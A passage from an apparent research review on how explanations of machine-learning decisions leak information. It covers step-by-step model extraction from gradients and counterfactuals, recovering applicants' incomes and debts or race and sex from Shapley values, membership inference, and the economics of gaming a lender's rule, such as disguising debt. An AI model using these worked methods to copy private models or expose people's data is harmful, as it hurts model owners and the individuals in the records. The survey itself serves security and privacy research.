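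*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) introduced extraction from gradients and extended it to a neural network with a single hidden layer of h units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The surfaces where units switch on or off divide the input space into cells. Within each cell the network is linear, so its gradient is constant.

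Crossing a single surface between two cells switches one unit on or off, and the gradient changes by exactly that unit's contribution. To find such a crossing, the attacker picks a random line through the input space and repeatedly halves a segment of it, keeping a half whose ends have different gradients, until the segment probably crosses only one surface. The difference between the gradients at its two ends gives the unit's weights, up to their sign. After h such searches, the attacker has the weights of all the units and finds their signs by solving a set of linear equations.

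The number of queries grows in proportion to h log h and does not depend on the number of input features. An attacker who sees only predictions needs more queries, by a factor roughly equal to the number of features. The proof applies only to this kind of network and assumes that the units' weight vectors are linearly independent and that the gradients are exact.

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the target's predictions and gradients. When the target was a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, while a copy trained on predictions alone needed 1,000. For the same kind of network on small colour photographs, the counts were 100 and 10,000. Each gradient for a 784-pixel digit contains at least 784 numbers, so using gradients reduces the number of queries much more than the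 amount of information received.

The advantage of using gradients shrank as models became more complex. With a one-layer digit classifier, gradients cut the number of queries by a factor of about 1,000. With VGG11 and ResNet-18, two deeper image networks, the factor was only about 10 at 75% accuracy. The copy's architecture also mattered, since gradients helped very little when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to imitate a VGG11.

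But gradients helped more when the attacker had no realistic images. With random noise as input, a copy of the small digit network reached 84% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while a copy trained on predictions reached 71% after 10,000 queries.

Services often smooth or otherwise process gradients before showing them, and the evidence on whether this hinders copying is mixed. Milli and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many slightly altered versions of the input, and found practically no difference from raw gradients. MEGEX, a later attack by Miura and colleagues, needs no real images. Oksuz and colleagues report that SmoothGrad and another processed gradient were useful to MEGEX on pictures of clothing and house numbers, but less effective on the colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset.

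MEGEX also shows that copying a deep network can take many queries even with explanations. On CIFAR-10, it reached about 81% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, while a comparable attack without explanations needed 20 million. Even 2.5 million queries would be hard for an operator to overlook.

### Reconstructing a decision tree

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so its boundary consists of flat pieces, each parallel to an axis. An attacker has to recover these pieces, since the tree has no weights. The attack in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) finds them one after another and is certain to find them all. It requires a service that returns the nearest counterfactual within any box the attacker specifies, or reports that the box contains none.

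Suppose the lender replaces its linear rule with a tree that approves anyone whose debt is at most 40 or whose income is above 70, with both features running from 0 to 100. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker starts with the whole input space as one box and submits its centre, (50, 50). The lender refuses. The nearest approved point is (50, 40), which differs only in debt, so the tree must have a threshold at a debt of 40. The attacker cuts the box in two there.
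2. In the lower box, where debt is at most 40, the centre is (50, 20). The lender approves, and the box contains no counterfactual. The attacker marks the whole box as approved.
3. In the upper box, the centre is (50, 70). The lender refuses, and the nearest approved point lies just past an income of 70. The attacker cuts the box there.
4. Neither of the two remaining boxes contains a counterfactual. The attacker marks one as refused and the other as approved.

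The attacker has now made five counterfactual requests. Two located thresholds, and three each confirmed that a box was uniform. No boxes remain, so the copy gives the same decision as the lender on every possible application. This is a stronger guarantee than high measured fidelity, which covers only the tested inputs. The attacker can also stop early and use the unfinished tree as an approximate copy.

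The same method works for random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, because a single larger tree can represent any forest. Khouna and colleagues copied forests trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida. A forest of five trees took about 74 queries on average, and a forest of 100 trees, with nearly 7,000 nodes, took about 130. The number of queries grew far more slowly than the size of the forests because trees in a large forest repeat much of the same logic. Two earlier attacks that train a copy on counterfactuals reached 98% to 100% fidelity with 3,000 queries, but that number was set in advance, so they may have needed fewer.

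COMPAS has only five features after preparation, three of them binary, which partly explains the low query counts. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the number of thresholds on each feature. For a tree with five thresholds on each of ten features, 50 in total, the paper's formula gives a maximum of about 121 million queries. Khouna and colleagues proved that no attack that repeatedly divides the space in this way can offer a better worst-case guarantee when its query count is compared with that of an ideal attacker who already knows the tree.

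The larger obstacle in practice is the service itself. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that deployed explanation services rarely return the nearest counterfactual inside a box the caller chooses. A lender that sends each refused applicant one counterfactual, for example, does not offer this.

### Training a copy on inexact counterfactuals

An attacker who can't meet these conditions can still train an approximate copy. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) were the first to do so with counterfactuals, in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*. Their attacker submits inputs, collects the decision and the counterfactual for each one, and trains a new model on the inputs and counterfactuals together. Each counterfactual is in the opposite class from its input, so the training set is balanced even if the lender approves nearly everyone.

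Oksuz and colleagues report that the copy reached about 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries on Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker knew each feature's distribution but not how the features were related. Giving the attacker several different counterfactuals per input improved the copy further, but the same variety gives applicants a choice of ways to qualify.

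The attack by Aïvodji and colleagues assumes that the service explains approvals as well as refusals, which a lender has little reason to do. If counterfactuals are available only for refusals, the copy's boundary tends to shift towards the refused side, so the copy approves people the lender would turn down. This happens because most training methods keep the boundary some distance from the examples, but these counterfactuals are labelled "approved" and lie almost on the true boundary.

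Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, corrected this drift by labelling each counterfactual as a borderline case, with an approval probability of one half, and penalising the copy only if its own estimate is lower. With 400 queries, this raised average fidelity on test data from 89% to 99% for a model of credit card defaults, and from 91% to 96% for one of home equity loans. The attacker in these experiments knew the structure of the target network. Results were one or two points lower when the attacker did not.

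Dissanayake and Dutta also analysed how the effort grows with the complexity of the model. Even on a curved boundary, the line from an input to its nearest counterfactual meets the boundary at a right angle, so each answer gives the attacker a flat piece that touches the curve. Many such pieces together approximate it. If the approved region is convex, meaning that it has no dents, the expected share of wrong decisions after n queries is at most proportional to

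n^(−2/(d − 1)),

where d is the number of features. With three features, doubling the queries halves this bound. With 11 features, halving it takes 32 times as many queries, and with 21 features about 1,000 times as many. In the authors' simulations the error fell faster than the formula predicts, but the general pattern explains why a single answer can expose a linear rule and not a complicated one.

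For neural networks with irregular boundaries, they give a lower limit on the probability of complete success. This limit falls as the boundary passes through more parts of the input space and as some of those parts become harder to reach from a randomly chosen input.

Inexact counterfactuals do less to prevent this kind of copying than the lender example might suggest. Dissanayake and Dutta compared several ways of generating counterfactuals for the home equity data, with 100 queries each. Fidelity on test data was 95% with the nearest counterfactuals in straight-line distance, 95% when the service returned the closest real record with the other outcome, and 92% with robust counterfactuals. Only the method that uses a neural network to generate realistic-looking applicants reduced fidelity substantially, to 80%.

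Khouna and colleagues found that the two earlier attacks often produced better copies from inexact counterfactuals than from exact ones. They attribute this to the greater variety of the inexact points, which do not all lie next to the boundary. Exactness matters much more to an attacker who calculates the rule from geometry than to one who trains a copy on examples.

### What attributions contribute

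Attributions can also reveal a linear rule. Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 15, and so a score of 60. For the applicant at (30, 20), the Shapley value of income is 3 × (30 − 40) = −30 and that of debt is −4 × (20 − 15) = −20. An attacker who doesn't know the averages can't work out the weights from these two numbers. But an applicant at (31, 21) would receive −27 and −24. An extra thousand of income adds 3 and an extra thousand of debt subtracts 4, so two explanations are enough to find the weights. This works for exact Shapley values of a linear score, calculated by replacing missing features with their averages.

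The values reveal much less about a model that isn't linear, because a feature's effect changes from one input to another. AUTOLYCUS, an attack that Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday published in 2024, instead uses attributions to choose its next queries. The attacker starts with a few known inputs from each class and requests a LIME or SHAP explanation for each input. The attacker then changes the features that the explanation ranks highest, submits the altered inputs, and repeats the process with the results. Finally, the attacker trains a copy of the model on the collected answers. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack closely copied a logistic regression for breast cancer with 100 queries. More complex trees required more varied starting data, and explanations of individual pixels did not provide enough information to copy an image classifier.

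These results do not show how much the explanations add to the leakage. To measure this, Magara and colleagues ran the AUTOLYCUS attack on six datasets and five types of model. They replaced the features that the explanation ranked highest with randomly chosen ones and left the rest of the attack unchanged.

On average, the ranking made no significant difference. Across the 30 combinations, choosing features by their SHAP ranking changed fidelity by −0.16 percentage points compared with random choice, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to +1.35. For LIME the change was −0.64 points, and its interval also included zero. Results varied widely between combinations. On a mushroom classification dataset, SHAP rankings raised fidelity by 9.8 points for a decision tree and lowered it by 11.2 points for a logistic regression.

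The feature ranges in LIME's explanations did help. LIME divides each numerical feature into ranges, and its explanation can show, for example, that an income between 28 and 41 counted against the applicant. AUTOLYCUS uses the ends of these ranges as starting values for new queries, which raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 points.

By default, however, LIME sets the ends of the ranges from its background data, not from the model. It places them at the quartiles, the values that divide the records into four equal groups, so an attacker with similar data can calculate nearly the same values. Magara and colleagues compared the attacker's own values with the service's in the 12 combinations where the ranges had clearly helped, and found that they worked equally well. In some cases, the attacker needed only one record per class to calculate them. The service's values had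 a clear advantage, averaging 5.4 points, only when the attacker had data from fewer than half of the classes.

Magara and colleagues then built CUTPURSE, an attack that never requests an explanation. It combines the attacker's own ranges with a more varied set of queries and searches for the boundary between inputs that received different decisions. CUTPURSE averaged 80.1% fidelity across the 30 combinations, while AUTOLYCUS averaged 76.3% with full explanations and 69.6% when the service withheld the ranges. CUTPURSE's advantage came from datasets with numerical features, and it did slightly worse than AUTOLYCUS on purely categorical data.

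A bank that switched off its LIME explanations to prevent copying would thus gain little against this attacker, who has relevant data, receives class probabilities, and builds a copy of the same type as the target. But the study used attributions only to choose features. It didn't test attacks that use their exact values, which reveal the weights in the lender example. Attackers can also train a copy to reproduce the attributions, as Yan and colleagues did in experiments on images. For models of graph data, such as molecules, Oksuz and colleagues report that an attack of this type gained up to 11.6 points of fidelity over one that used predictions alone.

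### What a copied model costs its owner

None of these studies estimates the owner's loss in money. The loss depends on what the copy is for, and Aïvodji and colleagues distinguish two motives. An attacker may want a substitute for a paid service, which has to predict real outcomes accurately. Or they may want a close imitation that reproduces even the model's mistakes, so they can study it in private, often to prepare for another attack.

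A copy of a model does the most damage to a company that sells the model's answers, such as a credit agency. A lender that uses its model only for its own loans loses a competitive advantage rather than sales, and the loss may be temporary. The copy reproduces the model as it was on the day of the attack. It doesn't include the repayment records the lender needs to update the model, so it becomes less useful as the lender retrains the original.

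Copying a lender's model can cause harm even if the attacker only studies the copy privately. The attacker can test thousands of applications on it without the lender noticing, and look for one that passes. Milli and colleagues list such gaming and the exposure of training data among the reasons a company might keep a model secret. Both may also harm other people, including honest applicants and those whose records trained the model.

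A copy can have high fidelity but little value. If a lender refuses 10% of applicants, a model that approves everyone has 90% fidelity and is worthless as a copy. Even a good copy's errors are likely to involve borderline applicants, the cases where a competitor most needs the lender's judgement.

Some copying may do the model's owner little harm. Dissanayake and Dutta suggest that applicants could use pooled explanations to estimate their chances before applying, since each credit card application can lower a person's credit score. The lender would then receive fewer applications that it would refuse.

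## How explanations reveal personal data

Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) warn that explanation methods leak private information about both the people whose records trained the model, such as a bank's earlier borrowers, and the people whose cases it decides, such as new applicants.

### Recovering an application from its Shapley values

Take the lender whose score is 3 × income − 4 × debt, and suppose its average applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 12, in thousands. For a linear score, each exact Shapley value is

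weight × (value − average).

An applicant receives a report that gives −30 for income and −32 for debt, but doesn't state either amount. An attacker who obtains the report can calculate both. Dividing −30 by the weight of 3 gives −10, so the income is 10 below the average of 40, which makes it 30. Dividing −32 by the weight of −4 gives 8, so the debt is 8 above the average of 12, which makes it 20.

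The attacker can learn the weights by comparing the reports on two made-up applications, as when copying the lender's rule, and then work out the averages from either report. For example, suppose an application with an income of 50 and a debt of 10 produces a report of 30 and 8. Dividing by the weights shows that the income is 10 above average and the debt is 2 below, so the averages are 40 and 12. The attacker can then decode any other customer's report. The decision alone would have shown only that that customer's score was below 50, so nearly all of this leakage is marginal leakage from the explanation.

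Ryotaro Toma, of Hiroaki Kikuchi's laboratory at Meiji University, proved the general result in *AIモデルの説明可能性 Shapley値からの属性推定リスクの評価とその対策*, a Japanese paper on inferring inputs from Shapley values. In a linear model, revealing a feature changes the output by the same amount whichever features have already been revealed, so averaging over all the orders changes nothing. Each Shapley value is therefore a linear function of one feature. Toma's attacker fits an ordinary linear regression that predicts each feature from all the Shapley values rather than just the matching one. This regression has n + 1 unknowns for n features, so n + 1 of the attacker's own reports are enough to recover every input with zero error.

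The attacker also has to choose a suitable method. In a small demonstration with random numbers, Toma recovered a linear model's inputs exactly with linear regression, but a decision tree recovered them with a mean error of 1.00. Some of the random numbers had a standard deviation of 1. When the target was a decision tree, linear regression had an error of 0.54.

A similar attack works on additive models, in which each feature contributes to the score through its own curve instead of a straight line. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) proves that SHAP values recover these curves if the features do not interact. In one example, even the default approximation in the SHAP software gave values almost exactly on the curve. An attacker can trace the curve for income by submitting their own applications, then look up which income matches the victim's Shapley value.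 If the curve both rises and falls, several incomes may share that value, and the attacker can't tell which is the victim's.

### Approximate values and complex models

Commercial services rarely meet the conditions for exact recovery. Toma and Kikuchi note in *Mitigation and Evaluation the Risk of Feature Inference Attack from AI Model* that cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure offer Shapley explanations. But customers of these platforms often use complex models, and services approximate Shapley values because computing them exactly for n features takes up to 2ⁿ evaluations of the model.

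In *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) tested whether reconstruction still works under these conditions. They trained their own models on six public datasets, deployed them on Google Cloud and Azure, and ran IBM's explanation toolkit locally. They therefore attacked the services' explanation methods, but not real customers' reports. The reports they attacked contained Shapley values without the inputs. Some explanation tools show both, so anyone who has the report can read the data without an attack.

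An attacker with similar data, such as a competing bank, submits those records to the service and trains a small neural network to reconstruct the inputs from the resulting Shapley values. With 100 queries, the estimates were off by about 10% of each feature's range on average. For incomes between 0 and 200,000, that would be an error of 20,000, so the attacker could tell a high earner from a low one but not learn an exact salary. In one test on the Adult census data, the average error was 7.7% of the range, compared with 19.3% for guessing from the typical distribution of the data.

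An attacker without such data can submit random inputs instead. For each feature in the stolen report, the attacker finds the random inputs with the most similar Shapley values and averages their values for that feature. If those values are too far apart, the attacker makes no estimate. With 100 queries, the attacker could estimate at least about 30% of features, with an average error of 14%. The paper calls this share the success rate, but it includes every feature the attacker estimated, however accurate the estimate was.

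How much protection a complex model offered depended on its type. With 100 queries on the insurance dataset, the attacker without similar data could estimate 95% of the features when the target was a neural network and 32% when it was a random forest. Neural networks often respond smoothly to each feature, whereas the many trees in a forest produce a jagged response that is harder to reverse. Luo and colleagues also tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce memorisation and so protect the people in the training data. It often made the reconstruction of new applicants' features more accurate, because it smoothed the model further.

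Approximation offered much less protection. Luo and colleagues varied the error in the Shapley values from a fifth of their range down to zero. For a model of credit card defaults built from boosted trees, the share of features that the attacker without data could estimate rose only from 46.9% to 48.2%. Under simplifying assumptions about the distributions, the information that a Shapley value carries about its feature is

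I = ½ log(σₛ² / σₑ²),

where σₛ² is the variance of the reported values and σₑ² is the variance of the approximation error. This is zero only if the two are equal, and then the report consists entirely of noise. For the same reason, the features that matter most to a decision are the easiest to recover. In the credit card data, the feature most strongly correlated with the output had an average error of 6%, while one that was barely correlated had an error of 28%.

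It is unclear whether LIME reports are safer than Shapley values. Luo and colleagues found that their attack on LIME was hardly better than guessing, with an error of 18.8%. Toma found LIME about as vulnerable as Shapley values. With 100 of their own reports, the attacker correctly estimated 62% of features from LIME and 65% from Shapley values. With 1,600 reports, the figures were 83% for LIME and 77% for Shapley values. An estimate counted as correct if it was the right category or a number within a fixed distance of the truth. The two studies used different explanation software, so the earlier result isn't a good reason for a bank to switch to LIME.

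Explanations of a model's decisions about images can help an attacker reconstruct those images. Oksuz and colleagues describe a 2021 attack in which Zhao and colleagues trained a network to rebuild an image from the model's prediction and a map of the regions that mattered. This worked better than using the prediction alone because the map preserves the image's layout, and it improved further when the service released a separate map for each possible class. Zhao and colleagues also generated substitute maps for models that release no explanations, which improved reconstruction there too.

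These attacks require access to another person's report, which an attacker might get if, for example, a company sends it unencrypted to a contractor that checks the model for errors. Luo and colleagues argue that a right to have personal data erased should extend to explanations. If a bank deletes an application but keeps the Shapley values, it may still hold most of the information in the application.

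### Inferring race or sex when the model never received it

An attacker may want only one sensitive fact about a person, such as their race or sex. An explanation can reveal this fact even when the model doesn't take it as an input, because other features can act as proxies. For example, if two groups tend to work different hours or have different occupations, their explanations will tend to differ too.

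*Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (Duddu and Boutet, 2022) tests whether an attacker can infer race or sex from a model's explanations, using four datasets covering income, reoffending, law school grades and credit cards. The attacker has a separate set of records that include race and sex, obtains an attribution for each record, and trains a classifier to predict race or sex from the attributions. The attacker then applies the classifier to the victim's explanation. The study measures success by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive guesses that are correct) with recall (the share of actual positives found) and has a maximum of 1.

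Duddu and Boutet compared their attack with an earlier one that uses only the model's predictions. Averaging their published scores over the four datasets, and over four attribution methods in the case of explanations, gives these results:

| Attribute | Did the model receive it? | F1 from explanations | F1 from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Sex | Yes | 0.86 | 0.79 |
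| Race | No | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Sex | No | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Explanations clearly helped the attacker when race or sex was one of the model's inputs, since each then had its own attribution. When the attribute was not an input, it still leaked, but explanations were on average no more useful to the attacker than predictions and added almost no leakage beyond them. The averages show that explanations leak more than predictions only in the first setting, although the paper concludes this for both and Oksuz and colleagues repeat its conclusion.

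Even high scores can overstate what the attacker learned. If 60% of applicants are women, an attacker who labels everyone a woman gets a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.75. On the credit card data, the attack on models that had not received the applicant's sex got similar scores, with a precision of about 0.60 and an F1 score between 0.72 and 0.74.

The risk also depends on what else the attacker knows. In the setting without race and sex, Duddu and Boutet let the attacker choose the other inputs, so the attacker already has the rest of the victim's record. An explanation computed from those inputs cannot, in principle, contain more information about race than the inputs do, and the attacker could try to predict race from them directly. The risk is more serious if an outsider has the explanation but not the application.

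### Counterfactuals copied from real people

Some services generate a counterfactual by searching their records for the most similar person who received the opposite decision. This guarantees a realistic example, but it can reveal that person's data to the applicant.

Suppose a bank refuses a 46-year-old vet in a small town and reports that it would have approved a 47-year-old vet in the same town with an income of 52,000 and a debt of 9,000. If this is a real customer, the applicant may well recognise them from their age, occupation and town, even without a name, and so learn their income and debt. Oksuz and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Goethals, Sörensen and Martens that calls this an explanation linkage attack, but they don't include the attack in their comparison of attack results.

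The attacker needs no access to the model, and no technical skill beyond recognising a person or matching the details against another source. The attack also reveals more than membership inference, because it exposes the record's contents as well as its presence in the bank's data. Explanations that consist of typical examples carry the same risk. ProtoDash, for example, selects a few representative records from a dataset, and these could be real customers' records.

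A bank can avoid copying another person's record into an explanation by starting from the applicant's own details and changing only what is needed to alter the decision. For example, "You would have been approved with a debt of 10,000" describes a hypothetical version of the applicant. Such a counterfactual can still help an attacker work out whether the applicant's record was in the training data.

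### Three signals of membership

Membership inference relies on differences between how a model treats records it was trained on and how it treats new ones. These differences are usually larger if the model is *overfitted*, meaning it has learned details of its training data that don't apply to other cases.

The average accuracy of an attack is a poor measure of the danger to individuals. An attacker who is certain about 1% of the records and guesses the rest has an accuracy of just over 50%, but has exposed that 1%. Researchers therefore also report the *true-positive rate*, the share of members that the attack flags as members, at a low *false-positive rate*, the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Random guessing makes the two rates equal. Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it flags 50 members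 and one non-member, so nearly all the records it flags are members. Among 1,000 members and 100,000 non-members, it flags 50 members and 100 non-members, so only a third are members.

One sign that a record was in the training data is the statistical pattern of its explanation. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on, so small changes to those inputs barely affect the output. This makes the attributions small and similar to each other. Shokri, Strobel and Zick used the variance of the attributions to distinguish training records from other records. Oksuz and colleagues reported that the complete attribution worked slightly better than the variance alone, and that raw gradients generally leaked more than attributions that had been processed more heavily.

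This signal can look strong on average but still identify few members with confidence. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories. The attack had an average accuracy of 71% to 78% across seven explanation methods, but it identified only 0.3% to 0.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The distance between a record and its counterfactual can also indicate whether the record was in the training data. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so a member may need a larger change to get the other decision than a similar non-member would. The attacker requests one counterfactual for each record and compares its distance from the record with the distances expected for members and non-members.

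Oksuz and colleagues report mixed results for this attack, which Pawelczyk and colleagues published in 2023. On a dataset of home equity loans, with one method of generating counterfactuals, it identified only 5.13% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, about five times better than chance. On census and diabetes data, several versions performed close to random guessing. In a 2026 study by Ezzeddine and colleagues, adding counterfactuals raised the accuracy of a different attack on brain-wave recordings from 58% to 77%. The two studies used different evaluations, so their results can't be ranked against each other.

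An attacker can also use an explanation to choose how to change the input and then observe how the model's output changes, as Liu and colleagues did in a 2024 attack on image classifiers. The model's confidence tends to fall differently for images that were in the training data (members) than for those that were not. Oksuz and colleagues report that in one CIFAR-100 experiment, the attack identified 2.2% to 3.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That is 22 to 37 times better than chance, though only part of the improvement comes from the explanations.

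Another 2024 attack, by Ma and colleagues, needs only the model's decisions and derives the feature importance itself. It targets only records that seem especially vulnerable, which increases the attacker's confidence in each inference, but the result does not describe the risk to a typical person in the data.

A published global surrogate can also expose the training data. Oksuz and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Naretto and colleagues in which the surrogate sometimes leaked more membership information than the original model.

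### DeepLeak's comparison of 15 methods

Ben Hmida and colleagues measured membership leakage from 15 explanation methods at their default settings. The attacker sees only the explanation, not the model's decision or confidence. The attacker first trains a *shadow model*, which imitates the target, on records they chose. Because they know which records were in the shadow model's training data, they can train a classifier to tell explanations of members from explanations of non-members.

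The targets were image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The table gives the percentage of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Guessing would identify 0.1% of members at that rate.

| Method | What it returns | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Features that are enough to keep the decision the same | 45.4 | 43.3 | 80.8 |
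| ProtoDash | Representative examples | 14.9 | 14.9 | 53.0 |
| Input × Gradient | Gradient multiplied by the input | 2.4 | 24.7 | 46.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients added up between a baseline and the input | 4.9 | 16.4 | 43.5 |
| DeepLIFT | Contributions relative to a reference input | 1.0 | 11.8 | 37.6 |
| SHAP | Approximate Shapley values | 5.0 | 11.8 | 28.8 |
| LIME | Weights of a simple local model | 10.3 | 10.3 | 21.5 |
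| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient with negative signals removed | 10.9 | 45.3 | 6.6 |
| SmoothGrad | Average gradient over noisy copies | 10.4 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Deconvolution | Gradient computed with altered rules | 16.1 | 48.5 | 5.8 |
| Saliency map | Size of the gradient | 5.2 | 18.8 | 5.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Refined version of Grad-CAM | 6.7 | 18.0 | 3.7 |
| VarGrad | Variance of the attributions over noisy copies | 6.8 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
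| Occlusion | Change in output when part of the image is covered | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | Coarse map from a late layer of the network | 1.0 | 6.8 | 0.4 |

On all three datasets, Occlusion leaked little and Anchors leaked a great deal. Most other methods varied too much to rank. Deconvolution exposed 48.5% of members on CIFAR-100 and 5.8% on the traffic signs, while DeepLIFT did worst on the traffic signs. Ben Hmida and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are the most vulnerable, but Anchors, which had the highest figure on two of the three datasets, doesn't use gradients. Some of the numbers are also uncertain. For example, they report 10.4% for SmoothGrad on CIFAR-100 in one comparison and 6.8% in another.

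The attack's strength depended heavily on how the researchers trained it. With the usual procedure, in which the shadow model's members and non-members come from the same distribution, it identified between 0.07% and 0.52% of members on CIFAR-10 across seven methods, which ranges from close to guessing to about five times better. Ben Hmida and colleagues obtained the much higher figures by taking the shadow model's non-members from a different distribution, so it is unclear how much the attack recognises training records rather than unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The researchers also ran each attack with 20 random starting points and reported the best result.

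The main experiments also helped the attacker by letting it know the target's architecture and train the shadow model on 10,000 of the target's 50,000 training pictures for each CIFAR dataset. When the attacker had separate pictures instead, the rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 10.4% to 5.7% for SmoothGrad and from 10.3% to 4.6% for LIME, but rose slightly for SHAP. Using a shadow model with a very different architecture reduced the rate to 0% for Deconvolution, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM++, but raised it for some other methods.

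The target models were also heavily overfitted. The CIFAR-100 model was correct on all of its training pictures but only 45% of new ones. Better training did not reliably remove the leak. When Ben Hmida and colleagues raised the model's accuracy on new pictures to 80%, the rate for Grad-CAM++ fell from 18.0% to 6.1%, but the rates for the other six methods changed by at most slightly more than one percentage point.

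These figures show how much an explanation can contain by itself, but they don't measure how much it adds to what an attacker could learn without it. They also concern pictures, so a bank that explains decisions based on income and debt can't use the table to estimate its own risk. It would have to run such an attack on its own model, with and without the explanations. The paper offers DeepLeak as a tool for such audits and for reducing the leakage.

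## How knowing the rules helps people game a decision

An explanation can show people how to change an application so that it passes. *Gaming* a decision means changing what the system measures to get a better result, without changing the quality it is meant to measure. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number is strongly correlated with success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can fill the attic with unread books. Companies and public agencies often cite gaming as a reason to keep their models secret.

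### The standard model

Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as a game with two moves. The decision maker first publishes a rule f, which gives each application +1 (approved) or −1 (refused). A person whose true features are x then presents the features y that maximise

f(y) − c(x, y),

where c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. Approval is worth 2 more than refusal, so a person facing refusal makes the change if the cheapest approved application costs less than 2. The decision maker tries to choose a rule whose decisions on the presented features match what people's true features deserve.

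Suppose a lender refuses anyone with more than 20 units of recorded debt, and an applicant owes 30. The loan is worth 6 to this applicant, and each unit of debt costs 0.5 to disguise, for instance by moving it into a relative's name. If the lender discloses the exact limit, the applicant disguises 10 units at a cost of 5 and gains 1. If the lender says only "debt too high" and the applicant guesses that the debt must fall by 15, disguising that much would cost 7.5, more than the loan is worth, so the vague explanation prevents gaming.

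But it can also deter an honest applicant. Suppose another person who owes 30 could really repay the debt, at a cost of 0.45 per unit in forgone spending. Repaying 10 would cost 4.5, which would be worthwhile. Repaying 15 would cost 6.75, so this applicant gives up too, although they would have qualified by repaying 10.

A lender can also publish a rule that accounts for gaming. Applicants in this example will disguise any amount under 12 units of debt, since disguising 12 would cost 6, which is all the loan is worth to them. If the lender wants to approve people who truly owe less than 20, it can set the published limit at 8, because only those people will find it worthwhile to get down to 8. The decisions are now right, but a creditworthy person who owes 15 has to spend 3.5 to get a loan they already deserved.

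Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding such rules when the cost of gaming has a simple form, such as the price of extra books. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable (NP-hard). They tested the method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, with simulated gaming. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

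### Gaming and improvement

The applicant who repays 10 units of debt has become a better borrower. The standard model still treats this as gaming, as it does every change, because people are judged by their original features. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, give a similar example of someone who learns what raises a credit score and starts paying debts on time. The motive is strategic, but the disclosure has taught the person to manage money better, and they probably become more creditworthy.

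Changing a feature is an improvement only if the feature causes the outcome. Reducing debt leaves more income for repayments, which makes default less likely. Buying books that nobody reads does not make a child a better pupil, because the books were only a sign of something else, such as parents who read. People can still game a feature that causes the outcome if they can change the record without changing the fact, as the applicant who disguises debt does.

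A model trained on past records learns which features correlate with repayment, but not which ones cause it. A counterfactual explanation computed from such a model can recommend a useless change as readily as a useful one. The lender needs other evidence, such as what happens to repayment when people change a feature. Gaming can supply some of it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Bechavod and colleagues which found that strategic changes may help a decision maker identify the causal features.

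Checking applications can discourage people from disguising debt without discouraging them from repaying it. If the lender detects and refuses a quarter of disguised applications, the expected value of the loan to a person who disguises debt falls from 6 to 4.5, which is less than the disguise costs (5). Someone who has really repaid would pass the check. Researchers have begun adding such checks to the standard model, and *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) is about audit risk.

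### When hiding the rule causes more errors

Hardt and colleagues write that secrecy "is not a robust solution" to gaming, because information about a model may leak and outsiders can often learn it from the decisions. Volunteers in Germany donated their data to a project that tried to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score. People can also work out a rule from counterfactuals, sometimes from a single one.

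Ghalme and colleagues studied what happens when people know a hidden rule only approximately. Suppose the lender sets its debt limit at 8 to allow for gaming, then keeps the limit secret. A creditworthy applicant who owes 15 hears about friends' results, guesses that the limit is 10 and gets the recorded debt down to 10, so the lender refuses the application. If the limit had been public, the applicant would have got the recorded debt down to 8 and the lender would have correctly approved the application.

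The *price of opacity* is the lender's error rate with the rule hidden minus its error rate with the same rule published. In this model, hiding the rule can turn approvals into refusals but never the reverse, because everyone who finds approval worth the effort gets it when the rule is public. Each of these refusals corrects an error if the applicant is unqualified and creates one if the applicant is qualified.

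Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding the rule must increase errors if

P(E) > 2 × err(f),

where P(E) is the share of people whose outcome changes and err(f) is the error rate of the published rule. Suppose the published rule is wrong about 5% of people and hiding it changes the outcome for 12%. At most 5 of those 12 percentage points can be corrected errors, since the published rule made no more than that. At least 7 points are new errors, so the error rate rises by at least 2 points.

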